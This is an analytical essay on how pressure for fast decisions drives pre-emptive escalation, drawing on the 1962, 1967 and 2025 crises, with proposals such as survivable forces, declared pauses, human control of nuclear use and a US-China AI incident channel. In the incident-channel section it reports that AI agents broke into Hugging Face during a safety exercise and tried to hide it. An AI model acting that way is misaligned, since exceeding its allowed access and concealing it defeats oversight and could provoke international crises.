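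During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the first two links of the loop were clearly present in Washington, where advisers feared both losing the chance to strike and looking weak. The loop stopped at the third link because Kennedy refused to act on those fears. Secrecy helped him, since he might not have had six days to deliberate if Moscow or the American public had known from the start that the United States had found the missiles.

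### June 1967

Five years later, Israel's government was in a similar position and decided that it was too dangerous to keep waiting. On 13 May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. The report was false, but Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into the Sinai peninsula, next to Israel. Arab rivals had mocked him for hiding behind the United Nations troops there, and he told those troops to leave. On 22 May he announced he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May.

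Israel mobilised its reservists but waited another two weeks to attack while its government sought American support. The wait was expensive because the reservists were a large part of the country's workforce. It also alarmed the generals, one of whom made almost exactly the argument in the second link of the loop. Michael Oren writes in *Six Days of War* (2002) that Ariel Sharon, then a divisional commander, told Prime Minister Levi Eshkol that by waiting Israel was throwing away its enemies' fear of it.

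Israel also used its apparent hesitation to its advantage. On 3 June the new defence minister, Moshe Dayan, gave journalists the impression that the moment for military action had passed, and the army sent thousands of soldiers home on leave. Two days later Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a few hours, and Israel won the war in six days.

Striking first gave Israel an advantage because Egypt's planes stood in the open at known bases a short flight away. In the threshold formula, Israel's loss from striking a rival that was only waiting (F) was close to zero or perhaps negative, since its commanders expected to win and the closed strait was already hurting Israel without a war. When F is that low, a government needs very little evidence of a coming attack before it strikes.

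It is still unclear whether Egypt was about to attack Israel. Egyptian commanders had prepared an attack for late May, but Nasser cancelled it after warnings from Washington and Moscow. In early June he told his officers to expect an Israeli attack and not to strike first. American intelligence predicted that Israel would win whichever side attacked first. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack.

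Of the four cases, this one comes closest to showing the whole loop. Each side's preparations gave the other less warning and more reason to fear, and both worried about their reputations. But the process took three weeks and required no advanced technology. It depended on exposed aircraft and a false report passed on by diplomats. Some of the pressure to act also came from the cost of keeping an army mobilised. Faster decisions would not have created that pressure, and better information might not have relieved it.

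### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The most recent of the four cases involved two nuclear-armed states, cruise missiles and large numbers of drones. This chronology relies mainly on an early reconstruction of the fighting, the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). *Four Days in May* warns that many details remain uncertain.

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blames Pakistan, which denies involvement |
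| 23–24 April | India suspends a treaty on sharing river water. Pakistan warns that diverting the water would be an act of war |
| 7 May, after midnight | India strikes nine sites that it links to terrorists. Within hours, Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft |
| Night of 7–8 May | Drones attack 15 places in India, according to its government. Pakistan denies sending them |
| 8 May, morning | Indian drones attack Pakistani air defences, including a radar in Lahore |
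| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan appears to send more drones, and India attacks four more air defence sites |
| 9 May, evening | US Vice President J. D. Vance calls the Indian prime minister and warns of escalation |
| Night of 9–10 May | India strikes Pakistani air bases. Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads |
| 10 May, evening | The two sides announce a ceasefire |

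India waited 15 days before responding, so it did not behave as if moving quickly was essential. Pakistan used the warning to clear people out of buildings that India might bomb. The wait did not look like weakness, because almost everyone expected India to respond. When it did, it avoided Pakistani military targets to show restraint. The Stimson Center suggests that this choice may have contributed to India's aircraft losses, since Pakistan's air defences were intact. India seems to have given up a military advantage for a political one.

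The fear of looking weak appeared later, in Pakistan. After the Indian attack on the morning of 8 May, some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government had invited it by not hitting back the night before. India said Pakistan had already hit back with drones, but the Pakistani public could not know this because their government denied sending any. What India described as a counterattack therefore looked to Pakistanis like new and unprovoked aggression. The two publics were judging their governments' response times by different sequences of events.

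False reports added to the confusion. Indian television channels ran invented stories that Islamabad had fallen and Karachi had been attacked. Pakistan claimed that Indian missiles had fallen short and landed near Amritsar, in India, a claim the Stimson Center thinks was probably fiction. No public evidence shows that these reports triggered a particular strike, but they made it harder for either government to explain a pause to its public.

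The gaps between moves shrank from 15 days before the first strike to about a day and then to a few hours. The geographical scope also grew. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports Pakistani drones and missiles at 36 locations on 8 May, up from 15 the night before. India also targeted Pakistan's air defences, which made Pakistan more vulnerable to the next round and so gave it more reason to act before it lost more of those defences.

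The shortest deadline came when India struck Nur Khan, an air base close to the capital and just over a mile from the organisation that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. BusinessWorld quotes Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, as saying that the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate". In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, claimed on television that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had political reasons to emphasise the danger, and nobody has confirmed the figure. If it is roughly right, Pakistan had almost no time to decide, but it still waited for the missile to land and then responded with conventional weapons. The political scientist Christopher Clary told Reuters that the strike may have seemed more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended.

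Confidence seems to have driven most of the escalation between India and Pakistan in May 2025. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries. She concludes that most of the escalation was deliberate, and that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control the fighting. They were confident that nuclear deterrence would hold, and slower weapons would not have removed that confidence. They therefore took greater risks with conventional weapons, a pattern specialists call the stability-instability paradox.

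People who managed a crisis, or who belong to the same circles as those who did, have a reason to describe it as controlled. McClafferty also found that Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how weak the incentives for nuclear use were. The Stimson Center notes that each side was sometimes surprised by the other's choices and probably mistook some measured responses for escalation.

The two countries' directors of military operations arranged the ceasefire by telephone, and American diplomacy played a large part. Vance called after intelligence had alarmed American officials, but the heaviest night of strikes came after his call, so outside pressure did not work at once. On the morning of 10 May, public statements in Pakistan also mentioned its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. By evening both governments could claim victory, which made it easier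 to stop. The fighting had killed fewer than 200 people.

### What AI did in 2025

Videos and wreckage show which types of drones flew. India used the Israeli-made Harpy and its newer relative, the Harop. Since the 1990s, the Harpy has been able to search for radar signals and dive at the source by itself, and it does not need machine learning to do so.

Claims about AI come mainly from the Indian side. India's government credited Akashteer, an automated network that combines radar data and helps to assign air defence weapons, with helping to stop Pakistani attacks. Indian officers later said that AI tools had helped them to combine intelligence and identify threats. These claims are plausible, since Pakistani drones and missiles did very little visible damage. But they do not show how much faster any decision became, or how much of the success was due to AI rather than ordinary radars, guns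 and missiles. Nothing public indicates that software chose whether or when either country would strike.

No known case shows AI driving the full loop. The American and Israeli operations against Iran in 2026 provide better evidence that AI can speed up targeting, but not that two rivals used it to shorten each other's time to decide. The older crises show that leaders can feel most of the same pressures without AI.

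### How rare pre-emptive wars are

Four famous crises are a poor sample, because historians remember the ones that went badly or nearly did. Dan Reiter studied wars more systematically in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He counted a war as pre-emptive if it began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, only three qualified, or about 4%: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the war of June 1967. Whether the First World War belongs on the list is open to dispute. Counts that also include preventive wars, which states start to avoid a worse war years later, are several times higher.

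Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains why preemptive wars should be rare. War is costly, so rivals usually have some agreement that both prefer to fighting, and a first-strike advantage eliminates every such agreement only if it outweighs the costs of war. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10, so both prefer any division that gives them at least 40. If striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning to 55%, each can expect 45 from a surprise attack, so only divisions that give each state between 45 and 55 satisfy both. At 60%, only an equal division satisfies both, and above 60% no division does.

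The same example shows how a first-strike advantage can matter without causing a pre-emptive war. At 55% the range of acceptable agreements has shrunk by half, so a misjudgement or a stubborn government is more likely to ruin the negotiations. If war follows, Reiter's method may attribute it to another cause. His count therefore measures how often fear of an imminent attack was the main cause of a war, but not how often haste contributed to one.

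Reiter also argues that attacking first hurts a state politically, a concern that shaped Israel's decision in 1973. On the morning of 6 October, its leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff wanted to strike first, as the air force had done successfully in 1967. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, mainly because Israel would need American help and could not risk looking like the aggressor. She gave up a military advantage, and Israel suffered heavy losses in the opening days of the war.

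Pre-emptive wars are rare, which is good evidence that the loop usually stops before anyone attacks, but weaker evidence that the danger is small. World War I, one of the three wars on Reiter's list, killed roughly ten million soldiers, and a pre-emptive nuclear war could kill far more in a day. Pre-emptive wars may also be rare because governments take care to prevent them. The superpowers feared a first strike, so they spent enormous sums hiding missiles at sea and protecting them in silos. If those precautions worked, the record shows only how rare pre-emption is between states that take them, and we can't infer from it what would happen if new technology made them less effective.

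### How states answer the first move

Data on crises, including those that never became wars, can show whether states usually answer force with force. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues studied 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (2024). The study was for a project supporting US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The researchers divided the start of each crisis into three steps (the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's reply) and classed each step as violent or non-violent.

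In their theory, a government deciding whether to wait faces a dilemma. Restraint makes its promises more believable but may make it look weak. Quick escalation makes its threats more believable but leads the rival to doubt that it would honour a settlement. They expected the result to depend on what the rival already knew about the government.

The data partly supported this. A peaceful first act was more likely to get a peaceful response when the challenger spent heavily on its military or had many allies. Strong states can apparently show restraint without seeming weak. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an hour of silence did little harm to a government whose resolve was not in doubt. Restraint also worked better when the state receiving it had an ally with many other commitments, perhaps because such an ally does not want to be dragged into a war.

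When the other side faced a grave threat, states were less likely to answer its violence with violence or its restraint with restraint, an effect the researchers had not predicted. In 36 crises, the actors saw little threat, yet all three moves were violent, as when India and Pakistan exchanged fire along their border in 2014. Beardsley and colleagues suggest that states hit back more freely when they do not expect the fighting to spread. That resembles the confidence that McClafferty found in 2025 more than the fear that drives the speed loop.

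The researchers confirmed five of the 18 hypotheses they tested, and they describe their explanation for the effect of the stakes as speculative. The findings are correlations, and strong states may choose peaceful first moves mainly in disputes that were unlikely to turn violent anyway. The largest gap for the speed loop is that the analysis records whether a state responded with violence but not how long it took. A defender that fired back within an hour counts the same as one that fired back after deliberating for two weeks, as India did in 2025.

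## Ways to slow the loop and their costs

The speed loop needs all four of its links, so a government can try to break whichever one would require the least sacrifice. It can reduce what either side gains by striking first, change what a slow reply means, protect its leaders' time to think, or try to keep its own machines and the rival's from triggering each other by accident. All of these options have drawbacks, and some work only if the rival takes part.

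### Forces that can afford to wait

In the earlier example of a large first-mover advantage, each government would strike once it was more than 57% sure that the other was about to. Suppose Torvia and Lesk are in that position, and Torvia alone moves its missiles from a few known sites onto submarines. A surprise attack by Lesk would now do Torvia less harm, because many of the missiles would survive, and do Lesk more harm, because Torvia would fire them in return. The losses in the table are invented.

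| | Both sides before | Torvia afterwards | Lesk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, striking a waiting rival | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| B, both striking | 70 | 70 | 85 |
| S, waiting while the rival strikes | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Lesk and Torvia both now need much stronger evidence of an attack before striking makes sense, even though Lesk hasn't bought anything or signed an agreement. Few other measures reduce the pressure to strike on both sides when only one side pays for them.

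Submarines are expensive, but cheaper measures can provide some of the same protection. Egypt built concrete aircraft shelters after losing most of its air force on open airfields in 1967. Spare communication lines also make it harder to cut weapons off from their commanders. A government that sends its submarines to sea or scatters its launchers only after a crisis has begun may look as if it is preparing to attack, so it should make such moves routine in peacetime.

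Survivable forces add little decision time if the war plan still depends on missiles in silos. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball urges the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution warning against keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The large powers have not taken up these proposals. The United States keeps the option to launch under attack, and the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is working towards launch on warning.

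Defenders of the option to launch on warning reply that a president who gives it up would lose the silo missiles in an attack and have fewer choices afterwards. The option's value depends on what else would survive. Suppose launching on a false alarm would do a state 95 units of harm, and riding out a real attack would do it 5 more units of harm than launching would, because its submarines could still retaliate. The state should launch only if it is more than 95 / (95 + 5), or 95%, sure that the attack is real. If nearly all its missiles were in silos, the extra harm might be 60 units, and the threshold would fall to 95 / (95 + 60), or about 61%.

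The earlier example of a false alarm in a crisis shows roughly how long it would take to become that sure. The leaders' belief in an attack would start at 5%, pass 61% after about 14 minutes, and pass 95% only after almost 24, when the first warheads would be about to land. A state with good submarines therefore gives up an option it should almost never use.

A state can also keep the option to act fast but stop relying on it, by training crews and writing plans on the assumption that the president will wait. This helps the state's own leaders more than it reassures a rival, because the rival cannot see which plan they would follow.

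De-alerting goes further and makes weapons physically slower to fire, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. Critics object that in a crisis both sides might rush to put the warheads back, and whoever finished first would have an advantage. That danger is real if all the weapons are in storage, but much smaller if each side keeps some submarines armed at sea, because neither could then disarm the other by finishing first.

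### Announcing a pause in advance

In the earlier table on response times, the rival's belief that a state with AI was resolved fell to 17% after an hour's silence, because resolved states answered faster than irresolute ones. A government could remove that difference with a rule about when it responds.

Suppose Lesk announces in peacetime that its cabinet will take at least 24 hours to answer any border incident, except to defend soldiers under fire. If resolved and irresolute governments both keep to such a rule, an hour's silence is equally likely from either, and the rival's belief that Lesk is resolved stays at 50%. Even if resolved governments broke the rule 10% of the time and irresolute ones 2%, silence would lower that belief only to 48%. The rule removes most of the reward for replying slightly faster, as batch auctions would for trading.

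Evans and Rand found that people read little into a decision's speed when something outside the decision-maker caused it. This suggests that a rule that delays decisions should be hard to change. A law requiring a full cabinet vote would explain a delay better than a promise from the prime minister.

Governments have been more willing to declare limits on their use of weapons than on how quickly they respond. India has a policy of no first use of nuclear weapons, which gives other states a reason, in advance, for why its nuclear forces would stay inactive during a conventional war. News India Times reported that India offered in October 2026 to turn this policy into a multilateral legal arrangement. However, India has no published rule about how long it takes to respond to an attack.

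A rival may use the waiting period to its advantage. Torvia could seize the disputed farmland in the first hour and spend the other 23 digging in. But only the time added by the rule counts, so if Lesk's cabinet would have needed 15 hours anyway, the rule gives Torvia nine more. Lesk can also use the pause to move its guns out of range, bring up reinforcements and call its allies. In 2025 Pakistan used India's wait to clear people out of likely targets, which probably saved lives and did India little harm.

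These replies fail if the first salvo would decide the war. Lesk should not promise to wait 24 hours while its guns stand where Torvia's launchers could destroy them in minutes. The exception for self-defence would not solve this, because the two sides would disagree about whether firing at a launcher that had not yet fired counted as self-defence. A government has to make its forces less vulnerable to a first strike before it can safely declare a pause.

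Torvia may also distrust Lesk's declaration. In June 1967 Israel encouraged the impression that it had decided to wait, then attacked two days later. Torvia would have to consider that Lesk might do the same, so the rule may protect Lesk's reputation for resolve without making Torvia feel much safer. Lesk could make the declaration more believable by following the rule in several small incidents where breaking it would have brought a real advantage.

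### Promises to keep humans in charge

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement set no limits on AI that detects missiles or prepares options, so it is safer to read it more narrowly than the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) does, which describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

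The accord followed failed talks earlier in 2024, when a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. The Chinese side dismissed the delegation's worries about runaway systems as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Both sides found a promise about nuclear launch easier to accept, perhaps because it restricted nothing that either was planning.

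Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 similarly calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any parts that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the vote as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, North Korea, Russia, the United States and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal.

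Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions, so those votes were not support for automated launch. But the three states were unwilling to let the Assembly set the terms, even though the terms were mild. Reporting on safeguards was voluntary, with an allowance for national security (UN General Assembly, 2025). ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step towards lower risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear-armed states and the rest.

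A wider resolution on military AI passed the same day by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia again opposed. It led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls this the first such meeting under UN auspices.

The Assembly also put AI in nuclear command on its agenda for 2026. In the debate that autumn, India supported the principle that humans should decide on nuclear use, while the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. At a conference in December, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, but none of the nuclear powers attended, according to Periódico Zócalo's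 *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

AI Frontiers dismisses such pledges as symbolic, arguing that Biden and Xi gave up nothing because no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of his or her life. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The article favours limiting weapons that shorten decision time instead, above all hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and so get much closer before they are detected.

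The criticism is mostly right about present plans, but it overstates how firmly leaders keep this decision to themselves. Cold War presidents pre-delegated nuclear authority, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter. A government that feared for its command system might be tempted to take similar steps again. A public pledge and a domestic law would force it to defend such a change if it acted openly, but neither could stop it from acting in secret.

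### Two minutes and a recommendation

The pledges don't define what counts as a human decision. Kimball calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because states haven't agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to account. In Blair's timeline of an American nuclear alert, a late radar confirmation leaves the president two minutes to choose. If a program has by then rated the attack as genuine and ranked the possible responses, the pledges leave unclear whether the president's choice counts as a human decision.

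The president can't check much in that time. With the clearing times used earlier, officers would recognise only 39% of false alarms within two minutes. The program also decides which options the president sees, and Kimball worries that such a menu will leave out creative solutions a person might have thought of. AI Frontiers notes that leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, which here would come from the program.

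Whether the president has control then depends largely on what happens if he or she refuses the recommendation. With submarines at sea, two minutes is enough for a president to reject it without understanding it, because the country can still retaliate an hour later. A president who believes that refusing means losing the whole arsenal can hardly refuse, despite having the same legal authority and equally counting as a human in the loop under the law.

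Militaries could measure human control in exercises by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones and counting how often the person in charge rejects them. If officers accept 19 of 20 planted errors, their control is nominal, regardless of the rules. An exercise could also compare officers who see the sensor evidence before the program's conclusion with officers who see the conclusion first.

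In the Hawk-Dove study, an enforced wait made players less likely to fight. This is weak evidence of how presidents would behave, but trying a mandatory pause would have few drawbacks for decisions that have hours or days to spare.

Each extra check takes up some of the decision time it is meant to protect. In a half-hour alert, a five-minute pause might use most of the time the president has to decide. Software that recognises faulty sensors, which Agahi describes, could recover some of this time. Otherwise, the president can gain time only by relying on forces that don't need an order before the missiles land.

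### Hotlines and accidents between machines

Diplomatic telegrams took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, so the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. A hotline lets a government explain a move before its rival has to guess what it means. It can also help end fighting, as in 2025, when Indian and Pakistani officers used their military hotline to arrange a ceasefire.

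A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. People also talk far too slowly to interrupt two drone swarms that react to each other within a second, so a call can at best prevent the second exchange.

An agreement on behaviour could reduce the number of first exchanges. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one for their navies in 1972, the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required crews to keep clear of each other's ships and not to simulate attacks on them, and officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. Horowitz has proposed a similar agreement for incidents with autonomous systems. It might set minimum distances between uncrewed vessels, or define signals for a drone to show that it is only on patrol.

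The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because a captain could see whether another ship had come too close. Each side can also observe a drone's distance and course, so a similar agreement for autonomous drones could regulate both without anyone inspecting software. The agreement could not establish why a drone had broken the rules. A state might blame a malfunction for a deliberate provocation, and its rival would have trouble proving otherwise. Regular meetings would help, because the rival would soon stop believing a state that reported the same malfunction every month.

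Kimball suggests talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. One version might be a list of nuclear sites that targeting software is programmed not to attack. Such a list would have been relevant in 2025, when India struck Nur Khan, the air base close to Pakistan's nuclear planners. A state could abuse the list by placing conventional weapons beside a protected site. To limit this, states could list only a few sites that everyone already knows about and treat any military build-up around them as a breach.

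Broader rules are mainly voluntary principles. More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for careful testing, senior oversight of high-risk uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The United States and China did not join the declaration from the 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Supporters plan to meet again in Nairobi in April 2027.

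Talks on autonomous weapons have gone slowly too. In November 2026 a UN weapons conference agreed to work on a possible agreement by 2028 but not to make it binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The conference decides by consensus among 128 countries, so any one of them can block a text, as América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos* explains. Support is much wider in the General Assembly, where 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

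### The US-China incident channel

The most promising recent step is a narrower agreement that the United States and China reached in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in whether they call the subject "super intelligence" or AI.

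The September announcement did not specify a start date, which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to reveal, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments were establishing the channel. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

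A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could address the danger that one country mistakes an accident for an attack by the other. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. If agents like these broke into the controls of a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave similar examples, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

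A guilty government might also call and claim an accident, so a call proves little by itself. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that a break-in was deliberate, and that the American government would call within an hour after 80% of accidents and 40% of deliberate attacks. After a call, China's estimate should fall to 18%. If no call comes within the hour, it should rise to 56%.

The channel would therefore create a new deadline. Silence from Washington after a break-in means little now, but once the channel existed it would look suspicious, even if the American government had not found out yet. Such a delay is quite likely. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July, the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

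Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. They could soften the new deadline by agreeing that a country may at first report only that it has begun an investigation. Evidence such as computer logs would make a country's claim that an incident was accidental more believable, but it might also reveal how that country's systems work. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects such information.

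### Checking a rival's speed

Most of these measures would do more if both sides adopted them and each could check the other's compliance, but this is hard with software. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot show whether a weapon waits for human approval before firing, and an engineer can change that setting an hour after a demonstration. Full access to the code might settle the question, but it could also show the inspector how to defeat the weapon. AI Frontiers adds that a rival's strength in AI is very difficult to estimate beyond the capacity of its data centres.

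A small model shows how good the checking would have to be. Suppose two rivals agree to stay slow, with the scores used earlier. Each has 3 a year while both comply. A side that secretly speeds up has 4 until the other finds out, and then both are fast and have 2 a year from then on. Let d be the chance each year of discovering a cheat, and δ the weight that a government gives to next year's security compared with this year's. Cheating gains one point a year until discovery and loses one point a year afterwards. All those later losses together are worth δ / (1 − δ) at the time of the choice, so complying is better when

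d ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

If δ is 0.9, an 11% chance of discovery each year is enough to sustain the agreement. If δ is 0.8, the chance has to be 25%, and at 0.5 even certain discovery is barely enough. Modest inspections could therefore support an agreement between governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time. In a crisis, a government may think that the next few days will decide everything. Its δ is then close to zero, and no inspection can hold it to the agreement. The model also understates the risk to the side that complies, which might lose a war before it discovered that the other side had cheated.

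States could instead adopt limits that satellites can check and that take time to reverse. If Torvia and Lesk both kept their rocket launchers 100 kilometres from the river, and the launchers drove at 50 kilometres an hour, each side would have two hours' warning of the other's launchers returning. Faster targeting software could not shorten the drive. Keeping missile submarines away from a rival's coast works on the same principle, though a hidden submarine is much harder to monitor than a truck. This approach does not work against cyber attacks, because they don't depend on moving weapons into range.

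Even a limit that both sides can check may favour one of them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability. They have some reason to, since a freeze would preserve the leading side's advantage. VOA quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A trade between different capabilities might suit both sides better than an equal freeze. For example, Torvia could pull back its launchers if Lesk moved the guns that threaten them.

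### Acting alone

A government does not have to wait for an agreement to take many of these steps.

| Measure | Can one state adopt it alone? | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines, shelters, spare communications | Yes, and it makes both sides calmer | Partly |
| Not relying on launch on warning | Yes, if enough forces would survive | Hardly |
| Declared minimum time before a reply | Yes, if the first salvo would not decide the war | Only in a real crisis |
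| Human decision on nuclear use | Yes | Hardly |
| Pulling launchers back | Yes, but it may leave ground undefended | Yes, by satellite |
| Hotline or incident channel | No | Yes, by using it |
| Rules for encounters between drones | Only in part | Yes, for distance and course |

One-sided restraint can even reduce the pressure on a rival to act fast, as when Torvia's two-minister rule let Lesk stop at 12 minutes in the earlier race. But Torvia alone bears the risk of being slower, while both countries benefit. A government is more likely to accept that risk if it would want the measure whatever its rival did. A better check on false alarms meets that condition, because a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on the government's own cities.

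Small states have fewer of these choices. Lesk probably can't afford missile submarines, and its guns can't defend the farmland from far away. It could still dig shelters for the guns, build decoys and keep several positions ready, so that Torvia could not be sure of destroying the guns in one salvo. Lesk's ministers might then require the border commander to phone for permission before firing, since they would no longer expect to lose the guns during the call.
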